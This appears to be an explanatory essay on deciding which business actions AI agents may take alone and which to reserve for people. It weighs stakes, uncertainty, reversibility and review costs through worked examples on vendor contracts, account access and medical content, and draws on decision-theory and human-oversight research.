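# Which business decisions to reserve for humans: criteria based on stakes and uncertainty

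## What it means to reserve a decision for a human

A reserved decision is one that an automated system may prepare but only a person may make. Companies have long kept some decisions for particular people. For example, a purchasing clerk may order paper but may not sign a ten-year lease. Companies have now begun to use AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps, using tools to do things such as send messages or change records. Someone has to decide which decisions an agent may make and which must wait for a person. One widely used criterion is that a decision should wait when the system knows too little and a mistake would do real harm.

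### Preparing, deciding and executing

Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing software detects that a vendor has delivered late five times in eight weeks. The software could draft a report for the purchasing manager, pause new orders from the vendor, or send a notice terminating the contract.

The report is preparation, because nothing changes for the vendor until someone reads it and makes a choice. Pausing the orders and terminating the contract each involve a decision (the choice among the options) and an execution (the act that puts the choice into effect). The two are hard to tell apart when an agent does both within a second, but a company can still divide them. If the manager chooses to terminate and the agent then sends the notice, the manager made the decision. An agent can execute a decision even if it only produces text, since sending a termination notice can end a contract.

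*Separation of Ownership and Control* (Fama and Jensen, 1983) similarly divides business decisions into initiation (making proposals), ratification (choosing which proposals go ahead), implementation and monitoring. Fama and Jensen argue that large organisations keep ratification and monitoring apart from initiation and implementation because the managers who propose and carry out a decision do not bear most of the loss if it goes badly. Small firms often skip this separation, which works because the owner who proposes and approves a deal also bears the loss if it fails. An AI agent bears none of the loss, so a company that lets it propose, approve and send a termination notice combines the steps without the safeguard that small firms have.

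*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) offers engineers a parallel scheme for choosing which functions of a system to automate and how far. It separates acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) applies this split to AI and reports, as a basic principle, that automating the decision brings fewer benefits and more problems than automating the steps before and after it. For the manufacturer, this favours having an agent collect the delivery dates and count the delays, a manager make the decision, and the agent send the notice. But this is a general tendency and does not identify which decisions are safe to automate.

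Preparation can also go wrong. A report that lists five late deliveries but omits that the manufacturer itself postponed two of them will push the manager towards termination. *When Does AI Augment Work?* (Wu, Ziems and colleagues, 2026) discusses a similar problem in social surveys conducted by an AI interviewer, where a researcher's final sign-off gives little assurance if the researcher cannot assess how the evidence was produced.

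### Stakes, uncertainty, information and reversibility

Stakes are the harm a wrong decision would do to the company or to anyone else. Uncertainty is how likely the decision is to be wrong, given what the decider can see. People often use the word "risk" for both, but either can be high while the other is low. Once a laboratory has confirmed that a food product is contaminated, the decision to recall it has very high stakes and hardly any uncertainty. Choosing between two subject lines for a newsletter may be close to a guess, but a bad choice hurts nobody.

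A system has low information when it lacks facts that would settle the decision, whether or not it reports doubt. Suppose the purchasing manager agreed to later delivery dates by telephone and nobody recorded the call. The system has only a record of five missed dates, and may report with 97% confidence that the vendor broke the contract. Good calibration, meaning that a system's stated confidence closely matches how often it is right, does not prevent this error. The system can be right in 97 of 100 cases with similar records, and this vendor can be among the other three. Doubt can also remain when the system has every relevant fact that anyone could look up today. A retailer with complete sales records, for example, still cannot be sure how many coats to order for next winter.

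Reversibility is how fully, how fast and at what cost someone can undo an action. It varies separately from stakes. An order for $200,000 of steel is a large commitment, but if the seller allows free cancellation for two days, the buyer can undo it with one message. An email that misspells a customer's name cannot be recalled, but it does almost no damage. Undoing an action also may not undo its effects. The manufacturer can lift a pause on orders in a minute, but it cannot recover the three days its factory stood idle for lack of parts.

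Some designers of agents already treat these properties as separate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical guide, gives a rule for escalation, which means handing a particular case from the system to a person:

$$\text{escalate} \iff p_{\text{success}} < \tau \;\lor\; \text{action} \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}} \;\lor\; \text{cost} > B$$

Here $p_{\text{success}}$ is the probability that the action succeeds, $\tau$ is a confidence threshold, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{irreversible}}$ is a set of irreversible actions, and $B$ is the most the agent may spend on its own. The symbol $\lor$ means "or", so any one condition is enough to bring in a person.

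The termination notice shows where such a rule is weak. Sending the notice costs nothing, so the spending limit does not catch it. The system is 97% confident, so the confidence threshold probably does not catch it either. Only the set of irreversible actions can stop the notice, and only if somebody included termination notices in it. The rule does not check for missing facts, and it counts the money an agent spends, which can be very different from the harm a mistake does.

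Wu and colleagues add verifiability, which is whether a qualified person can inspect the output and identify a failure. A manager who never heard about the telephone call will approve the same mistaken notice that the agent would have sent. When information is missing, involving a person helps only if that person has the missing fact or has the time and authority to find it.

### Four arrangements

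A company can involve a person in a consequential action in several ways. The table applies four of them to the termination notice.

| Arrangement | How it works for the notice | If no person does anything | Is the decision reserved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system may not act at all | The agent drafts the notice and the manager sends it | No notice goes out | Yes |
| A person approves first | The agent sends the notice once the manager approves | No notice goes out | Yes |
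| A person can stop the action | The agent sends the notice at noon unless the manager objects | The notice goes out | No |
| A person checks afterwards | The agent sends the notice and the manager reads a weekly log | The notice goes out | No |

The test in the third column follows an argument in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026). Baum and Laux find the usual phrases, a human "in the loop" or "on the loop", too vague, and ask instead what causes the outcome. If the process cannot produce a decision without the person's contribution, the person is a gate. If the process runs by default and the person can interrupt it, the person is a switch. They argue that the person's role changes in kind, not just in degree, between level five ("executes if the human approves") and level six ("allows the human a limited time to veto") of the automation scale proposed by Parasuraman and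 colleagues. For reserving decisions this seems right, because when the manager is ill or distracted, the contract stays in place under a gate but ends under a switch.

The second arrangement is called an approval gate, a point at which an automated process stops until a person approves or refuses the next action. It reserves the decision for a person but leaves the execution to the agent. The first arrangement reserves both, and a company can enforce it by giving the agent no means of sending notices. This is safer because a fault in the approval software cannot make the agent send a notice.

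*Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma, 2026) provides a template for specifying agents, with three tiers of actions. An agent may carry out actions in the autonomous tier without review. It may propose actions in the advisory tier but needs a person's approval to carry them out. It may never take actions in the prohibited tier.

A stop button is useful only if there is time to press it. An email takes a second to send, so a manager watching a live dashboard of outgoing notices can stop almost none of them unless the company builds in a delay. A check after a notice is sent can't stop it either. The manager can write to the vendor to try to withdraw the notice, but that is a new action, and whether it works may depend on the vendor. Otherwise, the check improves only later decisions.

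Rules written in advance are a harder case. Suppose the head of purchasing instructs the agent to terminate any contract worth less than $5,000 after four late deliveries. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, in which a person shapes the range of permitted decisions but leaves each individual decision to the system. By the definition used here, the company has reserved the policy and automated the terminations. That may be sensible for small contracts, but nobody has looked at this vendor and asked whether there was a telephone call.

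These distinctions apply to individual decisions, not to whole systems. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At one end, a person reviews and approves every action. At the two middle levels, the agent needs approval either at significant steps or only at critical ones, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount. At the other end, a person only observes, perhaps with an audit later. An agent at either middle level makes some decisions itself and leaves others to a person, so a vendor manager can't tell from the level alone whether the agent can end a contract.

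### Vendors, access and content

Ending a vendor's contract is the first of three example decisions used from here on. Both sides have something at stake, since the company may lose a supply it needs and the vendor may lose a large part of its income. The facts needed to decide often come from phone calls, side agreements and personal relationships, and are never entered in a database.

The second kind is changing someone's access to systems. An agent that monitors logins might suspend an account, restore it or give it wider permissions. Administrators can reverse any of these settings in seconds, but they can't always reverse the effects. A payroll clerk who loses access on payday cannot pay anyone, and taking permissions back from an intruder does not retrieve files the intruder has already copied. Waiting for a person can also do damage, because an intruder keeps working while the request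 waits for approval.

The third decision is whether to release medical or legal content. Most of the work is writing, but the decision comes at the end, when someone chooses to release the text, revise it or hold it back. A colleague can correct a wrong dose in a draft, but after release a patient may take that dose, or a client may miss a court deadline because a letter gave the wrong date. Arora and colleagues separate drafting from release in their example of an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent may draft discharge instructions for a clinician to review, but sending them to the patient is in the prohibited tier, along with signing discharge orders and changing standing medication orders.

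### Why the question became pressing

When chatbots could only produce text, people made most of these decisions by default, without any policy requiring it. Someone had to copy the draft into an email and send it, and that person could notice a problem first. That default disappears when an agent has tools to send emails, change records or alter permissions.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examined 177,436 tools on public servers that follow the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that directly change something outside the agent, rather than read or analyse data, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. One widely used package lets an agent send emails and manage permissions in a company's digital workspace, which covers much of what the vendor and access examples require.

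Stein's figure is an estimate of use based on downloads, and Stein could not observe whether anyone ran the tools afterwards. About 90% of the downloads were of tools for software development and related work, and most of the tools that act support medium-stakes tasks such as editing files. The study therefore shows that agents can increasingly act, but not how often companies let them end contracts or release medical advice.

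### Two errors

Any criterion for reserving decisions can fail in two ways. The obvious one is to automate a decision that a person should have made, as when the agent terminates the vendor that had permission to deliver late.

A company can also reserve so many decisions that review becomes a formality. Each reserved decision takes staff time and money, and waiting for a person to decide can cause harm. Where the law does not already require a person, the company has to weigh that spending and the expected harm from delay against the harm a wrong action would do. Too many requests also make each review less careful. If an agent asks for approval 300 times in an eight-hour shift, a single reviewer has 96 seconds per request, with no breaks. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) uses the term "approval fatigue" for what happens when people face one prompt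 after another and stop paying close attention to what they approve. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes this worse. The work is a position paper, and much of its direct evidence on agents comes from software developers, so it gives good reason to expect fatigue but does not establish how many approvals bring it on.

Baum and Laux conclude from such cases that a person who clicks "approve" on everything is still a gate, since nothing happens without the click, but provides no meaningful oversight. A well-prepared supervisor who can only interrupt the process may protect people better, although being able to interrupt does not make the decision a reserved one. If a reviewer approves everything, the company has reserved the decision on paper, but the agent makes it in practice. IMDA suggests watching for this by tracking how often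 reviewers override the agent and how quickly they respond.

Some people who build agents already require human approval only for certain actions. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) studied a public collection of "loops", the repeating work cycles that developers set up for coding agents. It found human approval in 36% of them, mostly where an action was destructive, financial, external or affected a live system. The paper recommends requiring approval at the irreversible step and leaving routine steps alone, partly because users trust plausible-looking plans too readily. For the same reason, reserving too many routine decisions for humans can weaken their review of important ones. A manager who has just approved forty reorders of printer paper is more likely to approve the termination notice that comes next without questioning it.

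## Comparing the cost of a wrong action with the cost of asking

Reserving more decisions for humans reduces losses from wrong actions but adds the cost of reviews and delays. A company can compare the two by estimating the expected cost of each, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A 5% chance of losing $400,000 has an expected cost of $20,000, roughly the average loss per case if the company faced the same situation many times.

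### The basic rule

Suppose an agent proposes an action, and the company can either let the agent go ahead or make the action wait for a person. Five quantities determine which is cheaper:

- *p* is the chance that the agent's choice is wrong.
- *h* is the chance that the person's choice is wrong, given the time and information the person has.
- *L* is the loss from a wrong choice, to the company or to anyone else.
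- *c* is the review cost, meaning the staff time and money that go into a person's decision.
- *d* is the delay cost, meaning the expected harm while the case waits for a person.

If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is *p* times *L*. If a person decides, the company pays *c* and *d* every time, including the times when the agent was right. It also still faces an expected loss of *h* times *L*, because people make mistakes too. Reserving the decision is therefore cheaper when

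$$pL > hL + c + d$$

Moving *hL* to the left shows what the company gets for its money:

$$(p - h)L > c + d$$

The left side is the loss that the person prevents, on average, by being more reliable than the agent. If the person is no more reliable, the left side is zero or less, and the review isn't worth paying for however high the stakes are. Dividing by *L* gives a break-even error rate for the agent, above which the company should reserve the decision:

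$$p^{*} = h + \frac{c + d}{L}$$

As the stakes rise, the fraction shrinks and the break-even rate approaches the person's own error rate. For very large losses, it is worth asking anyone even slightly more reliable than the agent.

The figures in the next three cases are illustrative and do not come from any real company.

**Ending a vendor's contract.** The agent is wrong in 5% of such cases and the purchasing manager in 2%. A wrong termination costs $400,000, counting both the company's loss of supply and the vendor's loss of income. A review costs $1,000, and letting the contract run for another day costs nothing (*d* = 0). If the agent acts alone, the expected cost is $20,000. If the manager decides, it is $9,000, made up of $8,000 for the manager's errors and $1,000 for the review. The company should therefore reserve the decision for the manager. The agent's error rate would have to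 fall below 2.25%, less than half its current rate, before the company let it end contracts alone.

Suppose an agent decides whether to give someone read access to a shared folder. The agent is wrong in 2% of cases and an administrator in 1%. A mistake costs $500, a review costs $20, and the request can wait. Acting alone has an expected cost of $10, against $25 for asking ($5 for the administrator's errors and $20 for the review), so the company should automate the decision. The two options cost the same when the agent's error rate is 5%. An agent that is wrong 3% of the time could therefore open folders alone, but it should not end contracts alone.

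**Suspending an account during a suspected attack.** The agent is wrong in 1% of cases and a security analyst in 0.5%. A wrong suspension costs $2,000 in lost work, and a review costs $50. An intruder may be copying files while the request waits, at an expected cost of $20,000. The total expected cost is $20 if the agent acts alone and $20,060 if it waits for the analyst, so the company should automate this decision.

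In the account case, even an instant review would not be worthwhile, because it would cost $60 to avoid an expected loss of $20. If the account belonged to a payroll clerk and a wrong suspension would cost $50,000, an instant review would be worthwhile, because it would cost $300 to avoid an expected loss of $500. But a delayed review would add $20,000 in delay costs, so the company should still let the agent suspend the account first and have an analyst review it afterwards.

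For the $2,000 suspension, the break-even formula gives an impossible error rate of about 1,000% because it treats the error rate *p* and the delay cost *d* as independent. They are linked, since waiting does no harm if there is no attack. If the delay cost falls in proportion to the probability of an attack, the break-even error rate is about 91%, so the agent should suspend the account even when the alarm is probably false.

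The rule also shows when careless review costs more than it saves. In the vendor case, this happens once the manager's error rate exceeds 4.75%. A manager who approves every proposal has the same 5% error rate as the agent, so the company spends $1,000 per case without preventing any errors.

### Chow's reject rule

Engineers weighed wrong answers against unanswered questions long before AI agents existed. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, studied machines that read printed characters, which worn print or electrical noise can make hard to identify. Such a machine can name a character or reject it. Chow gave each outcome a weight for its consequences and derived the system with the lowest expected cost. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, gave the best rejection rule and the general relation between how often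 a machine rejects and how often it errs.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule in modern notation, with a rejection cost that can differ from case to case:

$$\text{reject} \iff \max_z \eta_z(x) \le 1 - c(x)$$

Here $\eta_z(x)$ is the probability that $z$ is the correct answer for the input $x$, so the maximum is the machine's chance of being right if it gives its best answer. $c(x)$ is the cost of rejecting as a fraction of the cost of an error. The machine should reject a case when its chance of error is at least $c(x)$.

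Chow's rule is the basic rule with two terms removed. If the person who receives a rejected character always reads it correctly, *h* is zero, and if the character can wait, *d* is zero. The condition for asking then becomes *pL* > *c*, or *p* > *c*/*L*, which differs from Chow's rule only in how it treats exact ties.

In the vendor case, leaving out the human's errors lowers the break-even rate from 2.25% to 0.25%. An agent that was wrong in 1% of terminations would have to ask every time under Chow's rule, even though the manager would be wrong twice as often.

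A company can apply either rule without knowing the agent's exact error rate. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) illustrates this with a yes-or-no question and a rejection cost of 0.2. The machine should answer "yes" whenever the probability of "yes" is above 0.8, whether it is 0.88 or 0.96. Likewise, the owner of the shared folder only needs to establish that the agent is wrong less than 5% of the time. This is easier than measuring the exact rate, but a company may not be able to do even this for rare decisions.

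Chow (1957) also considered a different goal, making as few errors as possible with a fixed rejection rate. This is closer to the situation of a company whose reviewers can handle a limited number of cases. Suppose a manager has one free hour. Reviewing the vendor termination would prevent an expected loss of $12,000, while checking 20 disputed invoices would prevent an expected loss of $500 each, or $10,000 in total. The manager should review the termination, but the true cost of that hour is the $10,000 in expected losses that checking the invoices would have prevented, which is far more than an hour's wages. A company that includes only wages in *c* will reserve more decisions than its staff can review properly.

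### Acting, asking or doing nothing

Besides acting or asking, an agent can do nothing. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) analyzes when software should choose each option, using LookOut, a program that ran alongside Microsoft's email software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It could then fill in an appointment, ask the user, or do nothing.

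Horvitz begins with four outcomes: the software acts or does not act, and the user either wanted the action or did not. Each has a utility, a number for how good the outcome is. The expected utility of acting is

$$\mathrm{eu}(A \mid E) = p(G \mid E)\,u(A, G) + [1 - p(G \mid E)]\,u(A, \neg G)$$

where $A$ is the action, $G$ is the goal the user may have, and $E$ is the evidence in the message. A similar equation gives the expected utility of not acting. The two are equal at one particular probability, and the software should act only above it. Asking adds a third equation. Asking usually turns out better than acting when the user didn't want the action, and worse when the user did, because the question was a needless interruption. As a result there are typically two thresholds, with inaction below the lower one, action above the higher one, and a question in between.

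The folder case shows how this works, again with illustrative figures. An employee has just joined a new team, and the agent must decide whether to give her access to the team's folder. Granting access she doesn't need costs $500. Withholding access she does need costs $100 in lost time. Asking her manager, who always knows the answer, costs $20. The agent should do nothing if the chance that she needs access is below 20%, grant access if it is above 96%, and otherwise ask. If asking cost more than about $83, the agent should never ask, and should instead grant access if the chance is above about 83% and do nothing if it is lower.

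Horvitz adjusts the thresholds to the circumstances. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, so the software should require stronger evidence before it acts. When the user is in a hurry, failing to act does more harm, so weaker evidence should be enough. If the new employee had a deadline that day and lacking access would cost her $1,000, the agent should ask once the chance that she needs access passed 2%.

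LookOut could also take a smaller action when its confidence was low. If it could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the relevant week and left the rest to the user. A purchasing agent that detects a possible breach of contract could hold one new order for a day instead of pausing all orders. Limiting the action lowers *L*, which can make it safe to automate even if the agent is no more accurate.

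Unlike the business cases, LookOut asked users what they themselves wanted, which people can usually answer correctly. A purchasing manager has to judge whether a vendor broke a contract and whether a replacement exists, and may get either wrong.

### The person's own error rate

Parasuraman and colleagues, whose scheme separates analysing information from deciding and acting, also proposed criteria for how far to automate each function. Their secondary criteria include the automation's reliability and the costs of the outcomes of its decisions and actions, which correspond closely to *p* and *L*. Their primary criteria concern how automation affects its users' mental workload, awareness of the situation, complacency and retention of skills.

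Those effects change *h* in the cost rule. If an agent handles 99 out of 100 access requests, the administrator gets little practice and may judge the remaining one worse than before. A company that measures its staff's error rate before introducing an agent can therefore overestimate how effective their reviews will be afterwards.

A branch of machine learning called learning to defer builds human error into the system itself. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two components together: a classifier, which predicts the answer, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or a human expert should handle the case. The training data include the correct answers and the expert's past decisions. When every error costs the same and asking is free, the best policy is

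$$\text{defer} \iff \max_{y} P(Y = y \mid X = x) \le P(Y = M \mid X = x)$$

where $Y$ is the correct answer, $X$ is what the system sees, and $M$ is the expert's answer. The left side is the system's chance of being right and the right side is the expert's, both for this particular kind of case. The system defers when *p* is at least *h*. Mozannar and Sontag also allow an extra cost for consulting the expert, which can differ from case to case. If that cost includes both review and delay, the result is the basic rule. If the expert cost is a constant and the expert's errors drop out, the problem becomes Chow's.

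Comparing the system's error rate with the expert's can reverse a decision to ask the expert, because a case in which the system has low confidence may be hard for everyone. Suppose the system is wrong in 20% of a certain type of case and the expert is wrong in 30%. A system that used only its own confidence to decide might send all of these cases to the expert, which would increase the number of errors by half.

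When a classifier is too simple to handle every case, it can help to train it together with the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to a human expert. The alternative is to train the classifier first, then give each case to whichever of the two has the higher estimated confidence. Mozannar and Sontag construct an example where this fails. The expert is perfect on the larger of two groups, but a simple classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and separates neither properly. If it is trained with the rejector, the larger group goes to the expert and the classifier learns the smaller one well. In a purchasing department, this would mean training an agent on the kinds of contracts that managers judge badly, even if its average accuracy looked worse.

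The method needs many recorded decisions with known correct answers. Online platforms have these for content moderation, one of the uses Mozannar and Sontag discuss. A manufacturer that ends six vendor contracts a year has too few decisions, and it may never find out whether each termination was right. Several of the paper's experiments used simulated experts, so those experiments are evidence that the training method works, but weaker evidence that it would work with a particular company's staff.

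Later researchers extended learning to defer to cover several experts, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) continues that work. To apply the basic rule to several people, the company can calculate *hL* + *c* + *d* for each available person and choose the one with the lowest total. In the vendor case, asking the manager has an expected cost of $9,000. Asking an outside lawyer who is wrong only 1% of the time but charges $6,000 has an expected cost of $10,000, so the manager should decide. If the stakes were $1 million, the expected cost would be $21,000 for the manager and $16,000 for the lawyer, so the company should pay for the lawyer.

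### Rules that use "both" and rules that use "either"

Few companies will calculate five quantities for every action, but they can use simpler rules based on cut-offs. A "both" rule reserves a decision for a person only if the stakes and the uncertainty are both high. This is the natural reading of the criterion that a decision should wait when the system knows too little and a mistake would do real harm. An "either" rule sends a case to a person if any one warning sign is present. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* uses an "either" rule for escalation.

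Suppose the "both" rule reserves decisions for humans when the agent's error rate is above 4% and the stakes are above $100,000. Suppose the "either" rule reserves them when the error rate is above 4%, the action is irreversible, or the agent would spend more than $10,000. The two rules give the same result as the cost rule for the vendor, the folder and the suspended account. The table gives five illustrative cases, all with zero delay cost, in which at least one of the two gives a different result from the cost rule.

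| Decision | *p* and *h* | *L* | *c* | Agent acts alone | Person decides | Cost rule | "Both" rule | "Either" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause all orders from the only supplier of a part | 3%, 1% | $300,000 | $200 | $9,000 | $3,200 | Reserve | Automate | Automate |
| Release a leaflet on drug doses | 0.5%, 0.1% | $20 million | $5,000 | $100,000 | $25,000 | Reserve | Automate | Reserve |
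| Pay a disputed invoice | 30%, 5% | $2,000 | $40 | $600 | $140 | Reserve | Automate | Reserve |
| Send a newsletter with one of two subject lines | 40%, 35% | $50 | $15 | $20 | $32.50 | Automate | Automate | Reserve |
| Choose a supplier for five years from a demand forecast | 30%, 29% | $200,000 | $5,000 | $60,000 | $63,000 | Automate | Reserve | Reserve |

The rule that both stakes and uncertainty must be high fails when one is so large that the other hardly matters. An agent that is right about drug doses 99.5% of the time has low uncertainty, but with $20 million at stake, a review saves the company $75,000 on average. The stakes in the disputed invoice are low, but the uncertainty is so high that a $40 check pays for itself several times over.

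The "either" rule catches both of those cases but also sends the newsletter to a person, because nobody can recall an email. It misses the pause in orders, since the agent is 97% confident, can lift the pause at any time and spends nothing. It can also be dangerous when time is short. If the agent in the account case were only 90% sure it was seeing an attack, the rule would delay the suspension. The delay would still cost about $18,000, compared with an expected loss of $200 from acting.

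Some agents decide when to ask for help based on confidence alone. *VeriOS* (2025), a paper on agents that operate computers and phones, describes an earlier system called OS-Kairos that scores its confidence in each action and asks for help when the score is too low. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents that retrieve information as they work, describes the same pattern for high-stakes financial, medical and administrative tasks. The failures it lists include tired reviewers who approve everything and badly calibrated thresholds that cause constant interruptions. Even a perfectly calibrated threshold is a problem if the company uses it for every decision. The vendor case needs a threshold of 2.25% and the folder case needs 5%, so any figure between them is wrong for both.

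The way engineers implement a rule can make it even cruder. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* includes example instructions telling the model to escalate if its confidence is below a threshold, which relies on the model to judge its own confidence and to comply. The guide's example code for approvals gives each tool a yes-or-no setting that defaults to no approval. An email tool with such a setting needs approval for every message or for none, so a termination notice is treated the same as a lunch invitation unless the company builds a separate tool for termination notices.

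Simplification can also turn a comparison of costs into an "either" rule. Course slides by Mutlu, who teaches interaction design, reduce Horvitz's principles to four questions: whether acting is worth it, whether the system knows enough, whether the timing is right and whether the user can stay in control. The system acts only if all four answers are yes. This rule is easy to remember, but unlike Horvitz's equations, it stops a trivial action just as it stops an important one when the system doesn't know enough.

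Simple rules are still useful because they require no estimate of how often people err, and an employee can check in seconds whether the agent followed them. A company can keep most of these advantages by applying the cost rule once to each type of action to set its threshold. For example, the agent could always ask before ending a contract, ask about folders only when the error rate is above 5%, and suspend an account without waiting during a likely attack.

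### Harms that are hard to price

The cost rule may be incomplete, as the five-year supply contract in the table illustrates. On those figures, the agent should choose the supplier, because a manager would guess almost as badly and cost $5,000 more. Many people would still want a manager to make a $200,000 choice, for reasons the calculation doesn't include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on risk reports that several philosophers object to technical definitions of risk for leaving out things that a risk assessment should include.

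Harm to outsiders is the easiest omission to fix. Suppose that $30,000 of the $400,000 at stake in the vendor case falls on the company and $370,000 on the vendor. If the company counts only its own loss, letting the agent act costs $1,500 and asking costs $1,600, so it automates the decision. If it also counts the vendor's loss, asking is cheaper by a wide margin, so it reserves the decision for a human. The formula can include harm to others, but the company has little financial reason to count it, which is an argument for having someone outside the company set the rule. Delay can also harm outsiders. While an account stays open during an attack, the intruder may be copying customers' records, so the customers' losses belong in *d*.

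Expected cost can also understate the danger of a rare, ruinous loss. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $5 million has an expected cost of only $5,000, but a firm with $1 million in the bank would not survive the loss. In a 2025 paper on risk analysis for the Hoover Institution, Paté-Cornell calls probability multiplied by consequences a simple but insufficient definition of risk, because a risk-averse decision-maker puts more weight on the extremes. The firm can keep the same rule and count ruinous losses at more than their dollar amount, but someone has to decide how much more, since that can't be calculated from the rule itself.

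Rights are harder to fit into this comparison. Suppose an employee is entitled to have a person hear her side before the company permanently removes her access and ends her job. If the company values that entitlement at $50,000 and adds it to *L*, skipping the hearing will still cost less if the agent is accurate enough or the hearing is expensive enough. A right is supposed to rule out that trade. A better approach is to treat rights as limits that apply first. The company lists the decisions that a person must make whatever the cost, and uses the cost rule for the rest. The difficult part is then writing the list. If it covered every change to an employee's access, emergency suspensions would have to wait for a person, so it would need to separate temporary blocks from permanent removals.

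One argument for reserving a decision for a human is that someone should be able to explain it and answer for it. But a person can arguably answer for a policy without making each decision. The head of purchasing could approve the method the agent uses to choose suppliers, publish the reasons and take responsibility for the results. That seems adequate for routine purchases, but less so for a five-year contract, where the losing bidder may reasonably want someone with the power to change the outcome to explain the decision on its bid. A company can decide that this accountability is worth $3,000, the difference between the two options in the table, and reserve the choice for a manager even though the manager would make only slightly fewer mistakes than the agent. But it has to give the manager enough time and information to disagree with the agent, or the manager will take the blame for the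 agent's choices.

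## Missing information, unknown error rates and choices that cannot be undone

The cost rule requires a value for *p*, the chance that the agent's choice is wrong. Each example so far used an assumed value, but a real company often doesn't have one, and for some decisions it has no practical way to get one.

### When nobody knows the error rate

In the vendor example, the agent's error rate had to be below 2.25% before the agent could end contracts alone. A manufacturer that ends six contracts a year can hardly test for that. An agent that was wrong 39% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting all six right. To rule out an error rate of 2.25% or higher with 95% confidence, the company would need 132 correct terminations in a row, which would take 22 years.

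The company would also have to know which terminations were correct. But nobody can observe how a terminated vendor would have performed the following year, or how a replacement would have performed when the company keeps the vendor it has.

Access requests are much easier to check. A company may handle hundreds a week, and an auditor can ask each folder's owner whether the employee needed access. If the auditor checks 300 decisions and finds six errors, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 4%. That is below the 5% error rate that justified a review in the folder example, so the agent can continue alone.

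Even an accurately measured error rate can go out of date. A rate from an ordinary year is a poor guide to a year when a port strike delays every vendor, or to the agent's behaviour after its developer replaces the model. An audit can also repeat the agent's mistake. If the auditor relies on the same database as the agent, and the manager's call with the vendor was never recorded there, the audit will count a wrongful termination as a success.

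In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) distinguished three kinds of probability. People can calculate the odds in a game of chance, and an insurer can find the rate of house fires by counting. But a manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge its factory has too few similar cases to count, so any figure is an estimate. Knight observed that business people also estimate how reliable their estimates are, and that the result looks like a probability but has no objective basis. An agent's 97% confidence in a termination likewise has no objective basis until someone has compared many such figures with the outcomes.

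Knight accepted that the difference is one of degree, since no case is entirely unique. People also judge a decision by the general record of whoever makes it, which is partly how companies choose managers. But an agent's 10,000 correct folder decisions are weak evidence that it will decide well about contracts, because the two kinds of decision depend on different facts.

### Three sources of doubt

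A company that cannot estimate *p* can still ask why the right choice is in doubt. The answer determines what to do next.

The agent may be missing a fact, such as whether the manager agreed to later delivery dates. Someone has to check an email or call log, or ask the vendor, and the agent may be able to do this itself. Once it has the fact, it may choose as well as the manager would. A missing fact is therefore a reason to delay the decision, but not always a reason to reserve it for a human.

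An agent may also be unsure because a preference or policy was never stated. It may not know whether a partial delivery counts as late, or whether the company would pay 10% more for a punctual vendor. If nobody has written this down, searching the records won't help. The agent should ask whoever is responsible for the policy, and one answer may settle hundreds of later cases.

Finally, people may agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do. The purchasing manager may think five late deliveries justify termination, while the head of production thinks a vendor of twenty years deserves another chance. A person with the authority to decide then has to choose. Such disagreement is the strongest of the three grounds for reserving a decision for humans.

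A single document can involve facts, preferences and judgements. In a medical leaflet, the maximum dose is a fact, the reading level is the publisher's preference, and whether to recommend a treatment is a judgement if specialists dispute its benefits.

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar division for language models. If the model lacks knowledge, it should consult an outside source or decline to answer. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user. The third category is a question with several acceptable answers, such as a request to name any desert animal. A contested judgement is different because the vendor and the head of production will care a great deal which answer the company picks.

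A remedy that doesn't match the source of a model's uncertainty wastes effort. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) reports that clarifying an ambiguous question greatly reduced a model's uncertainty, but had little effect when the model lacked knowledge. Models are also poor at identifying the source. According to *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), they tend to attribute their uncertainty to an ambiguous question and seldom attribute it to their own inability to answer. A purchasing agent with this habit might ask the manager, "Do you want to end this contract?" when the useful question was "Did you agree to change the dates?"

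### Why a confidence score is not enough

A confidence score is a single number, so it cannot show which of the three remedies a case needs, and it may not fall when information is missing.

Van Buuren (2026), in *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, tested how a model's confidence changes when information is missing by gradually cutting the paragraph it needed to answer a question. The model, gpt-4o-mini, answered each question ten times, and its confidence was the share of answers that matched the most common one. On 148 questions chosen because they depended on the paragraph, removing it cut accuracy to 5%, but confidence was still 52%. Entropy, which measures how widely the answers are spread, followed the loss of accuracy more closely.

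But entropy also fails when the model makes the same wrong guess every time, as it did on 41 of the 400 questions in the full sample. Without the paragraph, the model took "AFC" to mean the Asian Football Confederation, when the question concerned the American Football Conference. The purchasing agent, which has no record of the call, could likewise repeat its analysis ten times and recommend termination every time. GPT-4o-mini is an old model and these were short factual questions, so the percentages may not carry over to current agents, but a newer model would still lack information that was never recorded.

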